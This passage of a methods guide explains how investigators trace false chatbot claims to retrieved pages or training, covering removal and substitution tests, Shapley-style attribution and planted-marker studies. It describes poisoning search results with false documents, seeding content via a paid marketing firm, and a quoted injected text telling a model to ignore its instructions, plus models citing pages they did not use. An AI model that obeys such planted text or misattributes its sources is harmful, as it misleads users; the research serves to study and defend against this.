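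Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. The statistical test checked only for improvements, so it can't show whether Claude's decline was real. The fact-checker also gathered its evidence through Google, so it is poor at catching falsehoods that are common in search results. And an average that barely changes, like GPT-5.4's, could mean that search corrected many answers and made almost as many wrong.

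Search helps most when the model couldn't have learned the answer in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots with and without search on the same news questions over 14 days, and turning search off raised their error rates by 31 to 46 percentage points. *CommunityFact* (2026) tested models on recent misinformation, and the weakest model with web access scored 75.6 out of 100 at judging the claims, higher than any model without it.

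Search can make a model less accurate when it already has a good idea of the answer. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated statistics on subjects such as pay and health. Search raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%.

An investigator can use these results as a rough starting point. If a false claim concerns a recent event, a model without search will often be wrong or decline to answer, and the accuracy of a model with search depends on what it finds. If the claim concerns a subject the model usually gets right without search, an error that appears only with search on is a stronger reason to suspect the search. The investigator still needs to test the claim itself with search on and off.

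### NewsGuard's figures for 2024 and 2025

A widely quoted statistic seems to show that search made chatbots much less reliable. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, attributes the rise largely to chatbots' adoption of real-time search, which exposed them to unreliable pages and to propaganda, including from Russian operations. (It has also audited one of these, the Pravda network.)

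This comparison is between two years, and search wasn't the only thing that changed. The companies had replaced their models, and new false claims were circulating. The chatbots also went from refusing to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 to answering all of them in 2025. The refusals kept the 2024 figure down, because a chatbot that doesn't answer can't repeat a falsehood.

Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false claims rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35% (35 out of 100), which is 9 points rather than the 17 in the headline figures. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts the chatbots refused in 2024 may have been the ones they were most likely to get wrong.

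NewsGuard's explanation could still be right. Search gave the chatbots access to false pages and probably made them more willing to answer. To measure the effect, someone would have had to run the August 2025 prompts on the August 2025 models with search off, and count refusals separately. If the models had refused a third of the prompts and repeated few of the false claims, that would have been good evidence that search was responsible. If they had repeated the same claims, the weights or the prompts would have been more likely sources.

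### Where the comparison misleads

**Turning search on or off can change the model or its instructions.** The separate OpenAI search models are one example. In a chat window, the user usually can't see whether the company adds instructions along with the search tool. An API gives more control, but mistakes are still easy to make. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to give all their models the same instructions, but when they checked their code, they found that GPT-5 mini had never received them. For three of the five models, turning search on also added a second request, which converted the model's written answer into a multiple-choice response. Saving the exact requests makes it possible to find such differences.

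**The model may not search even when search is on.** GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for only 2 of 200 questions about well-known facts, and Mistral Small searched for none. Models are likely to skip the search for a popular myth too, and both answers would then come from training. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, even though it often declined to answer because it lacked information.

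The investigator needs a record of whether each answer involved a search. The model may have searched even if its answer contains no link. The record also needs checking. The code that Pathirage and Srijomkwan used recorded every Gemini answer as having involved a search, because it looked for something that every response contains.

With a reliable record of when the model searched, the investigator can take the questions it searched for and compare its answers with those it gives to the same questions with search off. Comparing them with its answers to questions it didn't search for would be a mistake, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. In Kale's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78% of the time when it searched once and 35% when it searched twice. The extra searching may have confused it, but it may also have searched again because the question was hard.

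**A model that doesn't make the claim with search off may still have learned it in training.** Without search, the five models in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study declined to answer 43% to 77% of the news questions. When they did answer, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, far more often than chance. A model that declines to answer may therefore still have a relevant memory or be able to make a good guess.

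The form of the question also affects the result. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-70B factual questions in the ordinary way and then made it choose its answers from lists of names. Its score rose from 32.3% to 46.0% with the same weights. Part of the increase came from scoring, because the ordinary method marked some correct answers wrong for using a different name. A coder who looks only for the exact wording of a false claim would similarly miss answers that make the claim in other words.

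Retrieved pages may also prompt a model to recall something from its training that it doesn't produce by itself. In the *IRB* test, GPT-5 correctly answered 53.7% of the questions that it had failed from memory and for which the retrieval system hadn't found all the right documents. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents contained the answers, or that the retrieved documents helped the model remember them. If a false claim can surface in this way, it will appear only with search on, even though it comes partly from training.

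An investigator can test whether a model learned a false claim in training by turning search off and offering the claim as one of several answers, alongside equally plausible false answers invented for the test. The order of the answers should change from run to run, since models can favor certain positions. If the model picks the claim much more often than the invented answers, its weights probably contain the claim or something close to it.

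## Removing and replacing retrieved documents

An investigator who has the documents the model received can test which page a false claim came from by giving them back to the model with the same question and changing one thing at a time. Comparing answers with search on and off doesn't show which page was the source. The document tests also provide stronger evidence than the links in an answer, since a model can attach a link to a claim it wrote from memory.

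### Replaying a saved answer

For a replay, the investigator turns the search tool off and puts the saved documents in the prompt in their original order. The model can't fetch anything new, so any change in the answers comes from the changes to the documents or from chance.

The replay needs more than the basic record of the answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) recommends also saving the ranked results, the exact passages the model received and the reason it stopped searching. The passages matter most, because a page in the search results may never reach the model. When the researchers put a page with the right answer at the top of the first results, two search agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs.

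The investigator should first run the replay unchanged at least 20 times. If the claim appeared in nine of the ten original answers but only two of 20 replays, the record is missing something that affected the answers, such as an earlier message or part of the system prompt.

### Four changes to the documents

Suppose one of the saved pages credits Thomas Edison alone with inventing the light bulb.

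| Change | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the page | Whether the claim depends on this page when the others are present | Another page, or the weights, may supply the same claim |
| Remove every document | What the model writes from its weights and the question | The model may decline to answer |
| Replace the false claim with the true one | The effect of the false statement, with the rest of the page in place | The model may already know the truth |
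| Replace the false claim with a different falsehood | Whether the model copies the statement from the page | The model may notice the change |

Removing a page also shortens the prompt and moves the later pages up, which can affect the answer. One way to avoid this is to replace the page with an unrelated one. Pagadala and colleagues used neutral passages, probably on the same topic, that were within 10% of the originals' length.

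If the investigator corrects the page and the model stops crediting Edison alone, the false statement was contributing to the error. This doesn't prove that the model copies its answer from the page, because it may have learned the true history in training and given it once the false statement was gone.

Replacing a false claim with a different one gives a clearer result than deleting it, because a deleted claim could disappear from the answer for several reasons, such as the model becoming more cautious. The investigator first checks that the model never names, say, George Westinghouse when it has no documents, then replaces Edison with Westinghouse in every document. If the model now credits Westinghouse, it almost certainly took the name from the edited text, because neither its weights nor any other page is a likely source. If it still credits Edison, it is using its memory.

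Abbas and colleagues used this method to study six small models, but at first they edited only the text of the passages and not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but they counted the answer as coming from memory. In 31% to 95% of the cases they had attributed to memory, depending on the model, the original value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved their estimates.

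The model may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, gave the value from the passage, added the value from its training and said the source seemed wrong. The smaller models hardly ever did this. Larger commercial models may well do it more often, so someone should read the answers instead of just searching them for the new name. The replacement should also be plausible, since the models rejected absurd dates more often than believable ones.

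A successful substitution doesn't prove that the model needed the page. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values with no documents, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. So the investigator should also remove every document. If the model credits Westinghouse after the substitution and Edison with no documents, the page and the weights can each produce the myth. Blocking the page would then probably leave the myth in the answers, while correcting the page might remove it.

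### Dividing the credit among several pages

When several pages make the same claim, the investigator may want to know how much each one contributed. Let *N* be the full set of *n* documents and *v*(*S*) the probability that the model makes the claim when it receives only the documents in the set *S*. Some APIs return word probabilities, which gives *v*(*S*) directly. Otherwise the investigator must estimate it from how often the claim appears in repeated answers.

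The simplest measure is leave-one-out, the drop in probability after removing document *i*:

leave-one-out(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

In this invented example, pages A and B both credit Edison alone:

| Documents the model receives | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A only | 0.57 |
| B only | 0.58 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives page A a score of 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 and page B a score of 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03. Both pages look almost irrelevant, although together they raise the probability by 0.55. Differences this small are also hard to measure. An investigator who has to estimate the probabilities by counting answers would need about 4,600 answers with page A and 4,600 without it for a difference of 0.02 to be statistically significant.

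The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, handles redundancy better. It adds the documents one at a time, records how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and averages the result over every possible order:

Shapley(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, |*S*| is the number of documents in the set, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those documents arrive before *i*. With two pages there are only two orders:

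Shapley(A) = ½ [(0.57 − 0.05) + (0.60 − 0.58)] = 0.27

Shapley(B) = ½ [(0.58 − 0.05) + (0.60 − 0.57)] = 0.28

The two values add up to 0.55, the whole effect of the pages, but they don't show that the pages were redundant. Suppose instead that the claim has a probability of 0.60 with both pages and 0.05 with either page alone, because the model has to combine them. The Shapley values would then be 0.275 each, almost the same as before, although removing either page would now eliminate nearly all the false answers. The investigator should therefore report the four probabilities as well.

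Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional document. Six documents have 64 sets and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) suggests approximating the values with a rule of thumb of ten sets per document, or all possible sets if there are fewer. Twenty documents would then need 200 sets. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which compared the two measures, describes leave-one-out as less accurate but reasonable when computing power is limited.

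### ContextCite and its successors

ContextCite, a method from 2024, reduces the number of runs by assuming that only a few parts of the documents matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences or documents and measure the probability of the model's original statement each time. They then fit a linear model to the results:

log [*v*(*S*) / (1 − *v*(*S*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

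*x*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and the weight *w*ᵢ is that source's score. The logarithm on the left turns a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, which suits a linear model better. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). The penalty makes most weights zero, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

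A linear model can find redundant pages, but it doesn't describe their effect accurately. When it is fitted without the penalty to the four probabilities in the Edison example, it gives page A a weight of 1.65 and page B a weight of 1.70, so it correctly identifies both. But it predicts a probability of 0.77 with both pages and about 0.38 with one, while the true probabilities are 0.60 with both and nearly 0.60 with one. The predictions are wrong because the model adds the weights, as if the second page contributed as much as the first.

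Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on planted falsehoods in their paper *TracLLM*. For each question, they added five false passages to a large collection of documents and retrieved 50 passages. Any one of the false passages was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. Their own method, also called TracLLM, scores groups of passages, discards the lower-scoring half of the groups, splits the rest and repeats until only single passages remain. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Precision is the share of a method's chosen passages that were planted.

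| Method | Precision | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley, estimated from 10 random orders | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, with 500 random removals | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the planted passages were redundant. Giving the model one passage at a time did nearly as well as TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time, so it's a good first test. The test fails when the claim needs two passages. If Alice is taller than Bob according to one page, and Bob is taller than Charlie according to another, the model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither page alone will produce that answer.

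Other methods save computing by not rerunning the model at all. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) has a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each document supports each point. It then calculates Shapley values from the ratings, counting only the best available document for each point. On one set of questions that required several documents, MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens (pieces of text processed) as the full calculation. Its highest-ranked documents had an overlap of 0.88 with those that human annotators considered relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. KernelSHAP, an established way of approximating Shapley values, needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy.

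MaxShapley, which was designed to pay publishers fairly, is poorly suited to tracing a false claim. It measures whether a page supports the claim, so it would credit a page that repeats the Edison myth even if the model wrote the myth from memory. It would also miss a page that the model misread, because that page doesn't support the claim. ContextCite can detect a misread page, since removing that page makes the error less likely.

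However, methods based on removing text are also poor at telling whether a claim came from a page or from memory. Abbas and colleagues applied leave-one-out to claims whose source they had established by substitution, and it scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, which they tested on one model, scored 0.51. Its precision of 0.83 in the TracLLM test doesn't contradict this result, because the researchers in that test already knew that planted passages had caused the errors, and ContextCite only had to pick them out. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, it had to work out whether any page was responsible. An investigator should therefore use substitution to find out whether the model is copying from a page, and removal scores to find out which page.

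### Adding one false page

Researchers can also add a false page and measure what changes. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They wrote questions about these worlds and dropped any that GPT-5 could answer in at least two of four attempts without documents, so that the models had to rely on the articles. The models could search for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results.

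| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost completely with or without the false article. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls per question when the false article was present, barely more than the 6.5 it made otherwise, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers.

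These figures show that one page can be enough to cause an error. However, the drop in accuracy doesn't equal the share of answers that repeated the false claim, because the page can also lead a model to a different wrong answer. The models were probably easier to mislead about a fictional setting than they would be about Edison, because they had no prior knowledge that contradicted the article. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

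*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, adopted a specific false conclusion. For each of 100 real research tasks, the researchers made up a false conclusion and generated documents to support it. By default, these documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions. The researchers tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro).

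| False documents added | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

Without the documents, 0% of agents reached the false conclusion (first row), so neither the models' weights nor the rest of the web can explain it. The other rows show redundancy in practice. Removing one of the three false documents lowers the rate by only 1.5 points, so leave-one-out would attribute almost none of the 61-point effect to each document. If the three documents are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of about 20 points.

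An investigator can't rule out a page as the source just because the model identifies it as false when asked. In separate checks, five models with search access, including all three that powered the agents, had classified every one of these documents as misleading, but the agents still adopted the documents' conclusions while writing reports. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived before the research began and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the final write-up.

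The documents' position in the search results made almost no difference: adoption was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. Xiao and Yu, by contrast, found that most models adopted a wrong answer more often when it was at the top. Deep research agents may read further down the list than systems that answer short questions. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so their results don't show whether position matters. In either case, a replay should keep the documents in their original order.

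### When the model's earlier answer persists

A model sometimes keeps a wrong answer it has already given, even when it is shown documents with the right one. Pagadala and colleagues first asked four open models difficult questions without any documents and saved their wrong answers. They then asked the questions again with passages that contained the right answer, giving each model the same passages both alone and after a message stating its own wrong answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

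| Model | The assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently | The user insisted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |

A model like Nemotron can therefore repeat a false claim even when none of the documents contains it. The wrong answer originally came from the weights, but the model became more likely to repeat it once it was in the conversation. If the false claim wasn't in the first answer of a conversation, the investigator should run the replay both with and without the earlier messages. Starting a new conversation may be enough to get a better answer.

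A drop in accuracy can also hide different kinds of failure. When the user insisted on a wrong claim, gpt-oss failed to correctly answer 67 questions that it had got right without the suggestion. It declined to answer 34 of them and adopted the user's claim on only 19.

When the models had to search for themselves, a wrong earlier answer could persist because they never read the right page. Nemotron gave the suggested wrong answer in 21 of 100 runs and hadn't found the page with the right answer in any of them. Qwen3.5 gave it in 10 runs and had found the page in eight of them, but had opened it in only three. Giving the models the decisive passage instead of a neutral one raised accuracy by 22.4 points for Nemotron and 51.0 for Qwen3.5. Even then, Nemotron often kept searching, and in 19 of 51 runs it used up its search allowance and returned no answer. Counting only false claims would make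 those 19 runs look like successes.

### Hidden documents, new searches and indirect influence

Outside a company or a laboratory, the biggest obstacle is usually that the investigator can't see everything the model received. Chat services show links but seldom the text that reached the model. An investigator can save the linked pages and supply them to the same model through its API, but this reconstruction will lack the system prompt and any pages the answer didn't cite. Zhu and colleagues couldn't control what Google's Gemini Deep Research retrieved, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three. This shows that false documents can mislead the product, but not how often it would find such documents itself.

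Word probabilities are often hidden too. Wang and colleagues adapted TracLLM to work without them by comparing the wording of each new answer with that of the original. For a short factual claim, it's simpler to count how often the claim appears in the new answers.

If search stays on during the test and the investigator blocks a page, the model may search again and find a copy, or change its later queries and stop searching at a different point. The test then measures how blocking the page affects the whole system, which helps in deciding whether to block it but doesn't isolate the page's effect on the written answer.

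Substitution also needs a specific statement to replace, but a page can influence an answer without containing the claim. Wang and colleagues give an example with two malicious texts. One states that Bob's favorite phrase is "Pwned!", and the other tells the model to ignore its instructions and output Bob's favorite phrase. An investigator who searched for "Pwned!" would miss the second text, even though removing it would stop the model from giving that answer. If removing a page makes a false claim disappear but the claim isn't on the page, the investigator should check the page for an instruction to the model, a passage the model could have misread, or a fact it could have combined with another page.

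## Tracing citations and planted markers

An investigator who doesn't have the documents a chatbot received can still follow the links in its answer. These can lead to pages that contain the false claim, and often to the page where it first appeared. But a page can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. Researchers avoid this problem by planting markers, such as invented names, in pages they publish.

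### From the answer to the earliest source

The investigator starts by splitting the answer into single claims, because one sentence can mix true and false ones. "Edison, whose laboratory was in New Jersey, invented the light bulb and received a patent in 1880" contains three claims, and a page that supports the first and third may omit the second. Each claim should make sense alone, with names in place of "he" or "it".

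Statements about what other people say need a separate label, as in the audit *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025). For example, "Some websites credit Edison alone" is true even though the websites are wrong.

A language model can do the splitting, but it will miss some facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked the claims a model had extracted from 100 of Google's AI Overviews (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts.

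The next step is to open every cited page in the version closest to the time of the answer. Xu and colleagues often saved pages hours or days after the answers were given, which made some accurate answers look wrong. In their climate category, which was mostly weather questions, the cited pages seemed to support only 48% of the claims, mainly because the forecasts had changed.

If a page makes the claim, the investigator looks for its source by following the page's links, searching for its most distinctive phrases and checking web archives for older copies. An archived copy proves that the text existed by the day it was archived, while the date printed on a page may be wrong. The model may have received a later copy instead of the earliest page, and taking down the original won't remove that copy.

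Copied mistakes are the best evidence that an answer drew on a particular page. Suppose a page misprints the year of Edison's successful lamp as 1897 instead of 1879, and the chatbot also gives 1897. The investigator asks the question 100 times with search off and never gets 1897. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* tries, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 3% here. If the misprint appears in 60% of answers when the model has the page, it is at least 20 times as likely with the page as without it (0.60 / 0.03). The investigator should still search for other pages with the same misprint before concluding that the answer came from this one. A correct date would prove little, since the model could have found it anywhere.

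### Support, reading and dependence

A link raises three separate questions: whether the page makes the claim, whether the model received the page, and whether the answer depended on it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the model also retrieved the page and the page had a causal effect on the statement.

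| Page makes the claim | Model received the page | Answer depended on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The page was a source of the claim |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model had another source, such as its memory, and cited a page that agreed |
| Yes | No | No | The model recalled the link, or the system added it afterwards |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model misread the page or combined it with something else |
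| No | Yes or no | No | The citation is simply wrong |

Reading the page answers the first question, but the second requires a record of the pages the system retrieved, because a citation list can leave out most of them. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT's logs for a set of difficult research questions and counted 229 cited pages and 9,358 that were retrieved but not cited. The logs don't show how much of each page the model processed.

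Repeating the search by hand may not recover the pages either. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of Google results for the same query.

Answering the third question takes an experiment, such as removing the page or changing what it says. The answer is obvious for some systems, because they write the response first and then run a separate search for pages to cite, so their links can't show what the model used.

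### Citations added after the fact

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might have one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that says Berlin has the best nightlife. If it answers from memory and cites the nightlife document, a reader can see the mistake, but if it cites the first document, the answer looks exactly like one that came from that document.

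To test for this, they used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases from its answers, added them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. When the model had already cited a document for another statement, it cited that document somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases with the phrase and in 100% of cases without it. The 55% in the original study is therefore hard to interpret.

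The result for documents the model hadn't cited held up. When the researchers altered one of these documents, the model switched its citation to it for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two question sets with Wikipedia passages, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set with ordinary web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited the summary instead.

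This shows that a model can cite a passage because its words match, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned about Ledger from the article and attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words were in the plot summary, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

One study tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None showed a detectable improvement in citation reliability, and the test would probably have caught a change of about seven percentage points. A more accurate search agent may therefore have citations that are no more reliable.

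The substitution tests by Abbas and colleagues give more direct evidence. In these tests, most of the claims that the larger models made from memory still carried a citation. Automatic checkers, which judge whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at distinguishing these claims from ones that came from the documents.

That failure was partly due to the checkers. In the edited documents, the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its memory-based claims never contained the value it gave, so a person comparing the dates would have noticed the mismatch. But with unedited pages, even a perfect support checker would miss a memory-based claim whenever the cited page agrees with it.

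### How often cited pages support the answer

Vykopal and colleagues audited four chat assistants in the second half of 2025. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. For each claim, they wrote three prompts in the voice of a user who wanted to check it and three in the voice of a user who believed it. A language model split the answers into factual claims and judged whether the cited pages supported each one, a property the researchers call groundedness.

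| Assistant | Claims that the cited pages supported | Unreliable sources, as a share of rated sources | Average sources per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 2.3% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 2.0% | 20 |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 0.7% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 1.1% | 8 |

Unreliable sources were rare but could dominate an answer. When Qwen Chat cited at least one, such sources supported about 60% of the factual claims in its answer. (Some of the unreliable sources on the war in Ukraine belonged to the Pravda network.)

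A high groundedness score doesn't mean that an answer is true. If a chatbot accurately repeats a false page, as happens in retrieval-time contamination, the claim counts as supported. The score also doesn't show whether the answer depended on the retrieved pages. Many of the debunked claims had circulated for years, so the models could have learned about them in training and then found pages that agreed. The percentages are approximate because a single model judged every claim and saw only the five most relevant excerpts for each.

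Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, studied Google's AI Overviews on a much larger scale. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the pages each overview cited, and 11.0% of the claims lacked support.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
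| The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | An end time for the 2026 Oscars, based on the 2025 ceremony |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but one page says 2023 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page describes a flyby |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

A language model made these judgments, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98 of a sample of 100. The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share without support would fall to about 5.3%.

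A claim that appears on none of the cited pages could have come from a social media page, a page the overview didn't cite, or one of Google's own data feeds, rather than from the model's training. Those feeds probably supplied many of the weather figures. Citing more credible sites wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of unsupported claims, because a site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims.

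### Why markers give cleaner evidence

Ordinary facts appear on many pages and in training data, so an answer that matches a page may have come from somewhere else. An answer that contains a planted marker can only have come from the planted page or a copy of it, as long as the term had not appeared online or in any chatbot's answers before it was planted.

To check this, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai put their questions to ten AI search services before publishing anything and calculated

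prior presence = services that already gave a specific answer / services tested.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, required a value below 0.05. With ten services, this means none could have given one. For a topic that people already discussed online, they applied the same test to the markers alone. They also searched the web for the markers.

With markers, researchers can distinguish linking to a planted page from repeating its text, which they can't do from a list of links alone. The *citation rate* is the share of answers that link to a planted page, and the *marker rate* is the share whose text contains a marker, with or without a link.

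### The Fudan experiments

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on three harmless topics and questioned ten AI services daily for a week: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese products. Eight of the ten cited the articles on one topic, an invented concept, within seven days. The articles on the other two topics did less well.

| Topic | Services that cited a planted article | Citation rate after the first citation | Marker rate after the first citation |
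|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on an established topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The rates in the table exclude services that never cited the articles and days before a service first cited them. Across all 1,004 answers from that week, the citation rate was 17.5% and the marker rate was 7.5%.

After Perplexity first cited an article about the invented concept, it linked to the articles in 37% of its answers, but none of those 35 answers contained a marker. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited them in 86% and repeated a marker in 66%. A link is therefore weak evidence that an answer contains a page's distinctive claims. A missing marker is also weak evidence that the model didn't use the page, because it can use the page's general argument and leave out the marked details.

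The researchers then tested ten more invented topics, such as products, places and foods, with three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics led to at least one citation or marker, but with so few topics, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker.

In a longer run of the first experiment, the researchers deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day. Doubao still cited the articles about the invented concept on days 12 to 15, probably because of stored copies or an outdated search index. A dead link therefore doesn't prove that the model invented the source, and a claim that persists for a few days after its page is deleted isn't necessarily in the model's weights.

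Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing company $14 to publicize an invented research topic. The company put out 13 posts, and within an hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated the markers. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed, but it illustrates a limit of markers. A marker that appears in several posts identifies the campaign but not the page, so the investigator needs a different marker in each page to tell them apart.

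### Filling data voids

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, created 56 data voids (topics with little reliable coverage) and published one page about each. One page asserted that small aircraft are always red and cited an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" by a "Prof. Benji Nato", both invented as markers. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, and sorted the 504 answers into four categories.

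| Category | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The page's content appears with a link | 144 (28.6%) |
| Used | The content appears without a link | 5 (1.0%) |
| Listed | A link appears without the content | 7 (1.4%) |
| Absent | Neither appears | 348 (69.0%) |

The planted pages appeared in 31% of the answers. This average depends on the mix of pages, because the 15 that were hardest for search engines to find never appeared, and the rate for the other 41 was 42.3%.

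Citation tracing misses only the answers in the "used" category, which made up five of the 156 in which the planted page appeared. In the others, following links would have led to the page. The true number of misses may be higher, because the researchers could recognize uncredited use only from markers or invented statistics.

The 31% can include answers that doubted the false claim, because the researchers counted an answer as "cited" if it contained an inline link to the page. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or some hedging. That share was 41% when the user sounded skeptical, 25% when the user sounded excited and 16% when the tone was neutral. A skeptical tone didn't clearly keep the pages out of answers. They appeared in 28% of answers to skeptical prompts and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

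Identical prompts gave different results from day to day. The researchers waited until more than 80% of each model's outcomes matched its previous run, but almost a fifth could still differ. Someone who tests a marker once and doesn't see it should therefore try again on other days.

### What markers leave open

A search for an invented topic, such as Prof. Nato's study, finds nothing that contradicts the planted claim, whereas a search about Edison finds plenty of accurate histories. The low marker rate for the Fudan team's opinion topic suggests that existing coverage weakens a planted page's influence. But the invented product had a similarly low marker rate with no earlier coverage, so the kind of question probably matters too. People who ask which product to buy usually get an answer that compares the invented product with real ones.

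Guerra and colleagues didn't test well-covered topics for comparison. Their closest test used a page that attached a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company to the Epstein files, a heavily reported story. It appeared in one of nine answers, which is too few to establish a rate, so we can't assume that a false page about a familiar subject has a 31% chance of appearing.

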